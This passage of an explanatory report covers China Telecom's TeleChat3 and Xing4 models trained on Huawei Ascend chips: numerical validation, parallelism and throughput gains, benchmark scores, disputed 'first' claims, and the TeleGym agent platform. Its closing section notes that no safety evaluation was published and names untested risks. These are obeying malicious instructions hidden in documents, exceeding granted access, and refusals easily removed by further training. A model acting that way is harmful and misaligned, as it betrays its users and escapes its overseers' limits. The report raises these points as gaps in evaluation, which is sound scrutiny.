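
Computers round numbers, so the order of operations can change a result. In the 16-bit format float16, for example, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048. Adding 1 twice therefore changes nothing, while adding 2 at once gives 2,050. When thousands of chips add numbers in varying orders, small errors can accumulate until training goes wrong.

The team therefore compared each basic operation on the Ascend chips with a reference version on an ordinary processor (CPU), usually at higher precision. It allowed larger errors for operations that involved more additions. For 32-bit numbers, the limit was 0.0001 for fewer than 2,000 additions and 0.008 for 200,000. An operation that multiplies many numbers together caused one problem. It produced a tiny value, and the training step then divided by that value, which turned a harmless rounding error into a serious one, so the team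 set a lower limit on the input values in its tests.

It also compared whole training runs across hardware platforms. Engineers began with a tiny model on a single device, checked that the loss (the model's prediction error) matched, and then added devices and parameters until a difference appeared. In one project with thousands of devices, the loss matched at first but diverged once the model began to learn, so the fault had to be in how the platforms updated the weights. The engineers traced it to weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly to stop them growing too large. The software frameworks applied it differently, and fixing this brought the loss curves together.

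Such a comparison requires runs on at least one other kind of hardware, which Liu and colleagues do not name. They describe the general task as "migrating training workflows to NPUs", so the reference machines were quite possibly Nvidia GPUs. This is consistent with the claim that TeleAI trained the final models on Ascend chips from start to finish, but the preparation for that training may have relied on foreign hardware.

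### Keeping the chips busy

The team again split the larger models into pipeline stages, as it had done with TeleChat2. With p stages and m small batches of text, each stage has m units of work, but the whole pass takes m + p − 1 units of time because the last stage has to wait for the first batch to arrive. The idle share is therefore

(p − 1) / (m + p − 1).

With four stages and eight batches, it is 3/11, or about 27%. As before, the team gave each stage several separate slices of the model. With v slices per stage, each unit of work is shorter and the formula becomes (p − 1) / (vm + p − 1). Two slices per stage would cut the fraction in this example to 3/19, or about 16%.

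Huawei's *Pangu Ultra MoE* reports idle time of 18.98% without slicing and 10.49% with two slices. This formula gives almost exactly those figures for the paper's 16 stages if there were 64 batches. For one 438B TeleChat3 layout with eight stages and 64 batches, it gives a drop in idle time from 9.9% to 5.2% with two slices, which alone would make training about 5% faster. The TeleChat3 team reports a speedup of about 10%, but it also had chips exchange data while they were computing.

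A token's chosen experts may be on other servers, which causes another delay. To reduce it, the team copied the data between servers, had each server discard what it did not need, and then distributed the rest over the fast links inside the server, rather than sending every token directly to its experts.

| Change | Gain reported by TeleAI and Huawei |
|---|---|
| Interleaved pipeline with overlapping communication | about 10% faster training |
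| Three-step exchange of tokens between experts | about 15% higher throughput |
| New power-saving settings in the chips' firmware | 25–30% higher throughput on 4,096 devices |
| Processor cores reserved for training | 10–15% higher throughput on large clusters |
| Simpler memory management for input and output | 3–5% higher throughput on 4,096 devices |
| Automatic search for a parallel layout | tuning time cut from about 7 days to half a day |

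The engineers got the biggest gain by changing the Ascend chips' firmware to stop the chips from slowing down during training. Ascend chips slow down to save power when their operations are very short, and a mixture-of-experts model has many short operations. Having Huawei staff on the team presumably helped.

The automatic search mainly saved labour. It lists possible ways to divide a model among the chips, estimates the memory and time each would need, and balances the stages using integer linear programming, a standard optimisation method. On 4,096 devices, a training step took 39.97 seconds with its layout and 40.08 seconds with the best manual one, a difference of 0.3%.

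These gains do not show how efficiently TeleChat3 ran overall. MindSpore reports that optimisation raised the share of peak speed used for useful arithmetic by nearly 14 percentage points, but does not give the starting or final level. TeleAI reported a level of about 34% for TeleChat2, and Huawei 30% for its own large mixture-of-experts model. The TeleChat3 report also has no list of hardware failures like the one for TeleChat2.

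### Scores

MindSpore describes the 105B model as on a par with leading models in question answering, writing, mathematics, code and agent tasks. But MEXC's *China Telecom touts country-first AI models based on MoE architecture* (2026), a reposted news story, reported that China Telecom's own scores put TeleChat3 behind OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B (released in August 2025) on several benchmarks. The story did not name the benchmarks or give any figures. KrASIA's *China Telecom trains AI models on Huawei chips* also reported that the models lagged behind leading American ones, without giving figures.

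FlagRelease does give scores, but only for the 36B model:

| Test | On Nvidia H100 | On Moore Threads S5000 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 73.3 | 76.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 70.56 | 68.69 |

The test compares the same model on two kinds of chip. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so if each score comes from a single run, the scores differ by one problem. The figures suggest that the model works about equally well on both chips, but they don't show how the 105B model compares with GPT-OSS-120B.

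### Was TeleChat3 the first?

In January 2026 RCR Wireless News called the TeleChat3 models China's first large-scale mixture-of-experts models trained entirely on domestically designed chips. Another news story, *China Telecom develops country’s first MoE models*, said China Telecom was the first Chinese developer to show publicly that Huawei chips alone were enough to train such models.

Both claims are wrong, because Huawei had done it earlier. In May 2025, its Pangu team described a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, trained on about 6,000 Ascend chips. The paper presents the work as proof that Ascend can handle "all the training stages" of a leading language model. It also describes the same basic method of exchanging tokens between servers that TeleAI later used. Huawei released the weights of an updated version on 15 October 2025, according to its *openPangu-Ultra-MoE-718B-V1.1今日正式开源,部署指南来啦!*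 (2025), more than a month before the TeleChat3 report.

*PanGu-Σ* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes an even earlier example, a Huawei model with 1.085 trillion parameters, trained with MindSpore on 512 Ascend 910 chips. It processed 329 billion tokens in about 100 days. Less typically, it assigned tokens to experts using a fixed random table instead of a learned router. Two names on the paper, Teng Su and Xin Jiang, also appear among the Huawei co-authors of the TeleChat3 report.

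The MindSpore project claims more narrowly that TeleChat3 is China's first open-source, fine-grained mixture-of-experts model with at least a hundred billion parameters and "fully independent" training. Huawei had already released a 718B model with 256 routed experts per layer, so the claim holds only if "fully independent" also covers the software. Huawei trained that model with Megatron, a framework that originated at Nvidia, while TeleAI used Huawei's MindSpore. TeleChat3 may therefore be the first openly released model of its size and type trained with both Huawei's chips and Huawei's framework.

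## Xing4.0 and Xing4.1-Preview, September to December 2026

China Telecom's AI subsidiary launched the first model under the Xing name, Xing4.0-29B-A4B, on 17 September 2026. It is a small mixture-of-experts model for coding agents, programs that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips* (Faisal, 2026) dates the technical report on the series to 17 November. The weights of a much larger model, Xing4.1-Preview, were public by 23 November, when the Japanese site Local Model Watch listed them in *Xing4.1-Preview* (2026). The model formally launched at a China Telecom conference on 4 December, according to *中国电信Xing4.1-Preview* (谭, 2026).

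Both models come from the Xingchen AGI Lab. The lab belongs to the AI subsidiary, not to TeleAI, according to 第一财经's *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026), which cites Huawei. But this looks more like a reorganisation than a new team, because the people seem to be largely the same. The technical report, *TeleChat to Xing4* (Hu, Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), lists the first six names from the 2025 TeleChat2 report among its authors. China Telecom also still sells access to the new model through a TeleAI-branded platform.

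### What China Telecom released

Xing4.0-29B-A4B has 29 billion parameters, uses 4 billion of them per token and accepts 256,000 tokens of context. China Telecom posted it on GitHub, Hugging Face, Gitee, ModelScope and Modelers. A compressed version runs on a consumer graphics card, according to 东方财富网.

Xing4.1-Preview has 285 billion parameters, uses 17 billion per token and accepts up to a million tokens. It is on Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope. The full 16-bit files take up 521 gigabytes, and there are smaller 8-bit and 4-bit versions. The 4-bit version uses NVFP4, a number format from Nvidia, and needs about 190 gigabytes of memory, according to Local Model Watch's *「Xing4.1-Preview-NVFP4」1Mコンテキスト対応の285BのMoEモデル* (2026). The lab trained the model on Huawei's chips, but the NVFP4 version suggests it expects some people to run the model on Nvidia's.

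Faisal reports that Xing4.1-Preview is licensed under Apache 2.0, which would allow commercial use without conditions, but there is some reason to doubt this. Local Model Watch's *Xing4.1-Preview-MindSpore* (2026), about a fourth version for Huawei's framework, has a section on tests that the site did not run for licensing reasons, which would be odd under Apache 2.0. The first TeleChat repository also combined an Apache tag with a separate company agreement, so a business should read the licence file before building on the model.

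### A design for the Ascend 910C

The 910C, the Huawei chip behind Xing4.1-Preview, is fast at multiplying matrices. It is weaker at vector arithmetic, the element-by-element work between those multiplications, and at reading memory. Hu and colleagues therefore chose a design that turns as much of the work as possible into large matrix multiplications. They also limited the model to fewer than 300 billion parameters in total and fewer than 20 billion per token.

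The team first compared a 60-layer network with a 45-layer one that had wider experts. Layers have to run one after another, and each adds steps other than matrix multiplication, such as normalisation and routing tokens to experts.

| | 60 layers | 45 layers (chosen) |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward size of each expert | 1,536 | 2,048 |
| Routed experts used per token | 6 | 8 |
| Prompt-processing throughput | 1.00 | 1.20 |
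| Output throughput | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Training throughput | 1.00 | about 1.10 |

Counting the shared expert, the wider network does about 70% more expert arithmetic in each mixture-of-experts layer, and about a quarter more in total. It is still faster, which supports the team's view that the overhead of each layer was slowing the chip down. Hu and colleagues write that the change preserves the model's quality, but they give no quality scores for either version.

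Long inputs put the most strain on memory. The model compresses its record of earlier tokens with latent attention, as TeleChat3 did, but latent attention alone still requires comparing each new token with the whole record. Xing4.1-Preview therefore adds sparse attention, a method from DeepSeek. A small network called an indexer scores the earlier tokens with little computation, and the main attention step uses only those with the highest scores. The indexer still adds computation of its own, so the layers share its results. According to 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026), one layer in four selects the tokens and the next three reuse its selection.

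Sparse attention alone raised prompt-processing throughput to 2.67 times that of latent attention, and sharing the indices raised it to 4.68 times. Output throughput rose much less, to 1.27 times. These figures come from Huawei's simulator, set to 32 chips and 256,000 tokens of context. Hu and colleagues warn that real deployments may do worse, and they report no speed measurements at the full million tokens.

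The last change is speculative decoding. A language model normally runs once for every token it generates. With this change, a small five-layer draft model predicts the next seven tokens at once, and the large model checks all seven in a single pass and keeps those before the first one it rejects. Checking several tokens together gives the chip larger matrices to multiply, and the standard form of the method doesn't change the output probabilities. On six sets of mathematics and programming problems, the team measured 2.67 to 3.77 times the normal output speed. The gain was largest on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, where speed rose from 35.7 to 134.7 tokens per second, presumably because short, conventional code is easy to predict.

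### Splitting the model across the chips

TeleChat2 and TeleChat3 used pipeline stages, which leave chips idle while they wait for one another. The team removed the pipeline for Xing4.1-Preview and relied on Huawei's SuperPoDs, groups of chips with very fast links between them.

Each chip in a SuperPoD permanently stores only a slice of the model's parameters. Just before computing a layer, the chips send each other their slices of it, and afterwards they discard the slices they received. They fetch the slices for the next layer while still computing the current one. Together, the chips in each SuperPoD hold a complete copy of the model, and each SuperPoD works on different text. The SuperPoDs use the slower links between them only to combine their gradients, the corrections that training makes to the parameters.

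The team timed this and three further changes on 1,024 chips, using passages of 262,144 tokens.

| Setup | Time per training step |
|---|---|
| Pipeline, simple schedule | 36.4 s |
| Pipeline, several slices per stage | 34.2 s |
| Sharding within SuperPoDs, no pipeline | 31.8 s |
| Sharding, with one chip computing each matrix update | 28.9 s |
| As above, keeping costly results in memory instead of recomputing them | 26.9 s |
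| As above, but with early training of the indexer instead | 24.5 s |

Cutting the time from 36.4 to 31.8 seconds raises throughput by 14.5%, but the report's abstract gives 16.1%, probably because of rounding. The technology outlet 智东西 (Zhidongxi), in *国芯训国模，真交卷了* (2026), quotes the lab's technical director, Zhu Qingjun, as saying that the time fell from 36 seconds to 31, and 36 divided by 31 is 1.161. Both figures somewhat overstate the improvement because they compare the new method with the simple pipeline schedule. TeleAI had already used the better schedule for TeleChat3, and the gain over that schedule is 7.5%.

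The biggest saving came from the indexer. The team now processes its separate training error signal layer by layer instead of keeping the data until the end of the step. Hu and colleagues tested this change and the one that stores results that take a lot of computation individually, each against the 28.9-second version, so the table doesn't show how long a step takes with all the changes combined.

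A further gain came from managing the CPUs that feed work to the AI chips. Reserving CPU cores for training and moving background tasks elsewhere raised throughput by 1–2% on 512 AI chips and 5–10% on 8,192. In a larger cluster, one late chip keeps more chips waiting. The report describes six configurations for testing the two measures separately but gives results only for both together.

### TeleGym

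For post-training, the lab built TeleGym, a platform on which the model practises agent tasks. TeleGym prepares a sandbox with files and tools, runs the model there through an agent program, and records each step and the final result. According to 量子位, these programs include Claude Code, OpenCode and China Telecom's own TeleAgent. Tests score the coding tasks, while a program or another model scores the office tasks. The lab uses these scores for reinforcement learning.

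Agent tasks vary greatly in length, and waiting for the slowest would leave chips idle. The lab therefore runs the tasks and the training on separate groups of chips. When new parameters are ready, a long task pauses, then continues under the updated model with its files and history intact. The system records which version of the model produced each part of the task's output, because the learning method requires the probabilities that the older version gave to its own words.

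### What the company has documented

Hu and colleagues say they pretrained the 285B model on 8,192 Ascend 910C cards with MindSpore, and they describe their pretraining methods in enough detail for another team to try them. They refer to the model only as the 285B member of the series, but its size and layout match Xing4.1-Preview. Huawei and the Shenzhen campus of Harbin Institute of Technology took part in the work.

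It does not give the number of training tokens or the length of the run, but its timings allow a rough estimate. In each 31.8-second step, 1,024 chips process 16 × 262,144 tokens, or about 132,000 tokens per second. At the same efficiency, eight times as many chips would process 15 trillion tokens, the amount used for the 105B TeleChat3 model, in about 165 days. Shorter passages and the later improvements would reduce that time, so the run would fit between TeleChat3 and November 2026.

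China Telecom's launch text claims more than the technical report. In DoNews' *星辰大模型Xing4.1-Preview正式发布 以技术创新推动国产AI普惠应用*, the company describes the chips, the framework and the whole training process as domestic. The report names no hardware for the post-training of the 285B model. The software it names for that stage is not MindSpore but Slime, which manages the reinforcement learning, and SGLang, which generates the answers and began as an American university project. The report claims that the 29B model was trained "entirely on Ascend NPUs using MindSpore", but doesn't separately describe how the lab did it. These claims also don't establish who made the 910C's components, which in some samples came from Taiwan and South Korea.

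Several widely quoted figures come only from the company's livestream on 28 November. According to 量子位, the team said its chips at first reached 60% of the training efficiency of Nvidia hardware with the same computing power, and eventually 93%. The team also put the cluster's availability above 96%, while 智东西 reports availability of 81.8% at first and 99.1% later. The two outlets may be describing different clusters or using different definitions of availability. The technical report has no availability figure or comparison with Nvidia, so outsiders cannot check the 93%.

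### How good is Xing4.1-Preview?

The technical report gives speed measurements but no scores for the quality of the model's answers. China Telecom has promoted the November 2026 results of SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark series from the group behind the older CLUE language tests. Xing4.1-Preview scored 96.2 for agent tasks, joint third with Tencent's Hy3. GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 shared first place with 96.6. Xing4.1-Preview also came third for code with 73.3, ten points ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731. 谭 attributes the Xing4.1-Preview scores to data that China Telecom supplied.

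The model card has a more demanding set of tests, which Local Model Watch reproduced on 25 November. The lab's own measurements supply the Xing4.1-Preview column. (Four days later Faisal wrote that the card had no benchmark scores, perhaps after reading an older version.)

| Test (score in %) | Xing4.1-Preview | GLM-5.3-Flash | GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
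| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 89.3 | 88.8 | 91.9 | 90.7 | 93.9 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 92.0 | 88.0 | 89.3 | 98.5 | 100 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, hard subset (software engineering) | 74.5 | 72.7 | 84.3 | 60.8 | 88.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 28.7 | 32.8 | 41.9 | 12.1 | 33.8 |
| HLE-Diamond, with tools (expert questions) | 52.3 | 47.3 | 48.7 | 53.5 | 70.0 |
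| AutomationBench (agent tasks) | 52.3 | 48.8 | 53.3 | 38.8 | 60.5 |
| Agent's Last Exam (agent tasks) | 20.2 | 26.3 | 28.5 | 25.2 | 35.4 |

On these figures, Xing4.1-Preview is competitive with the lighter Chinese models of the summer but clearly behind DeepSeek's October release, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017. The card gives scores for both models on 14 reasoning, coding and agent tests, of which the DeepSeek model won 13 and tied the other. The gap is wide on agent tasks, where SuperCLUE had put the two models 0.4 points apart. SuperCLUE's agent test is probably too easy to separate the top four models, which all scored above 96. SuperCLUE's coding result is more informative, and the card supports it, since Xing4.1-Preview beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 on five of seven coding tests.

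All these scores come from China Telecom or a Chinese benchmark group and cover only Chinese models, so they don't show how Xing4.1-Preview compares with the best American models.

智东西 tried the model on five tasks, including replanning deliveries after a product sold out, writing three consistent documents from scattered office material, and a backend programming exercise. Its reviewers were impressed by the planning and business writing, but found the model less reliable at keeping small facts consistent across several long documents. They also found weaknesses in how its code would behave when run. The five tasks used about 60,000 tokens in total and cost less than a tenth of a yuan. The trial shows what the model can do, but the reviewers reported no scores and did not give the same tasks to a rival model. The article is also enthusiastic about the launch and its free-token offers, which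 makes its praise somewhat less reliable.

### Is it the largest model trained on Chinese chips?

Faisal calls Xing4.1-Preview the largest open-weight model trained entirely on China's domestic AI stack. This is wrong if it refers to chips, because Huawei had released the weights of its larger 718B Pangu model, trained on Ascend chips, more than a year earlier. Among models in general, LongCat-2.0, from the delivery company Meituan, is larger still, with 1.6 trillion parameters. Meituan finished training it in June 2026 on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, according to *美 반도체 규제 맞선 中⋯자국산 칩으로 AI 개발 가속* (정, 2026), which cites the state-run Global Times.

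Xing4.1-Preview may still be the largest openly released model pretrained on Huawei's chips with Huawei's MindSpore framework, since Huawei did not use MindSpore for the 718B model.

The claim attracted attention partly because of its timing. In November the United States extended its chip restrictions to Chinese companies that use American chips in data centres abroad. According to Techkoll's *China Telecom säger att dess nya öppna AI-modell tränats enbart på Huawei-chip* (2026), the South China Morning Post presented the model as a sign that China is adopting its own technology faster while American chips become harder to get. But the new restrictions cannot have prompted this model, since Faisal dates their start to 19 November, two days after the technical report.

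Chinese chipmakers have found Nvidia hardest to replace for training. In June, Feng (2026) reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that they were doing well at running finished models but struggling to support training.

The lab is now training a trillion-parameter Xing model on Ascend chips, and in the livestream its engineers described some of the difficulties. At one point the larger model predicted its training text better than the 285B model did, yet scored worse in tests. The engineers traced this to small numerical differences between the software that trained the model and the software that ran it, 量子位 reports. The 285B model had worked despite differences at the level of a percent, but for the larger one the team had to align the two programs layer by layer until they agreed to within 0.00000008. Some data that had caused no trouble at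 285B also made the larger model's training unstable. China Telecom has not given a release date.

### Safety evaluations

Hu and colleagues report no safety evaluation of either Xing model. The TeleChat3 training report also includes no safety evaluation. The data filtering and annotator instructions for the first TeleChat models were precautions and don't show how the finished models behave.

According to 东方财富网, the research firm IDC rated TeleAgent, China Telecom's agent product, well above the general industry level on several measures, including one for safety and control. The rating came out around the launch of Xing4.0 and before Xing4.1-Preview. It also applies to a product with its own permissions and checks, which people who download the weights do not get. The security assessments behind Chinese registrations don't help outsiders judge the safety of the weights either, because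 the regulator's public list does not include their results.

The lack of safety evaluations in the technical report matters more for these models than it did for the early chatbots, because China Telecom designed Xing4.1-Preview to run commands, edit files and work for long periods without supervision. The lab has published speed measurements and coding scores, but these don't show how often the model follows malicious instructions hidden in a document, whether it stays within the access it was given, or how easily further training removes its refusals.
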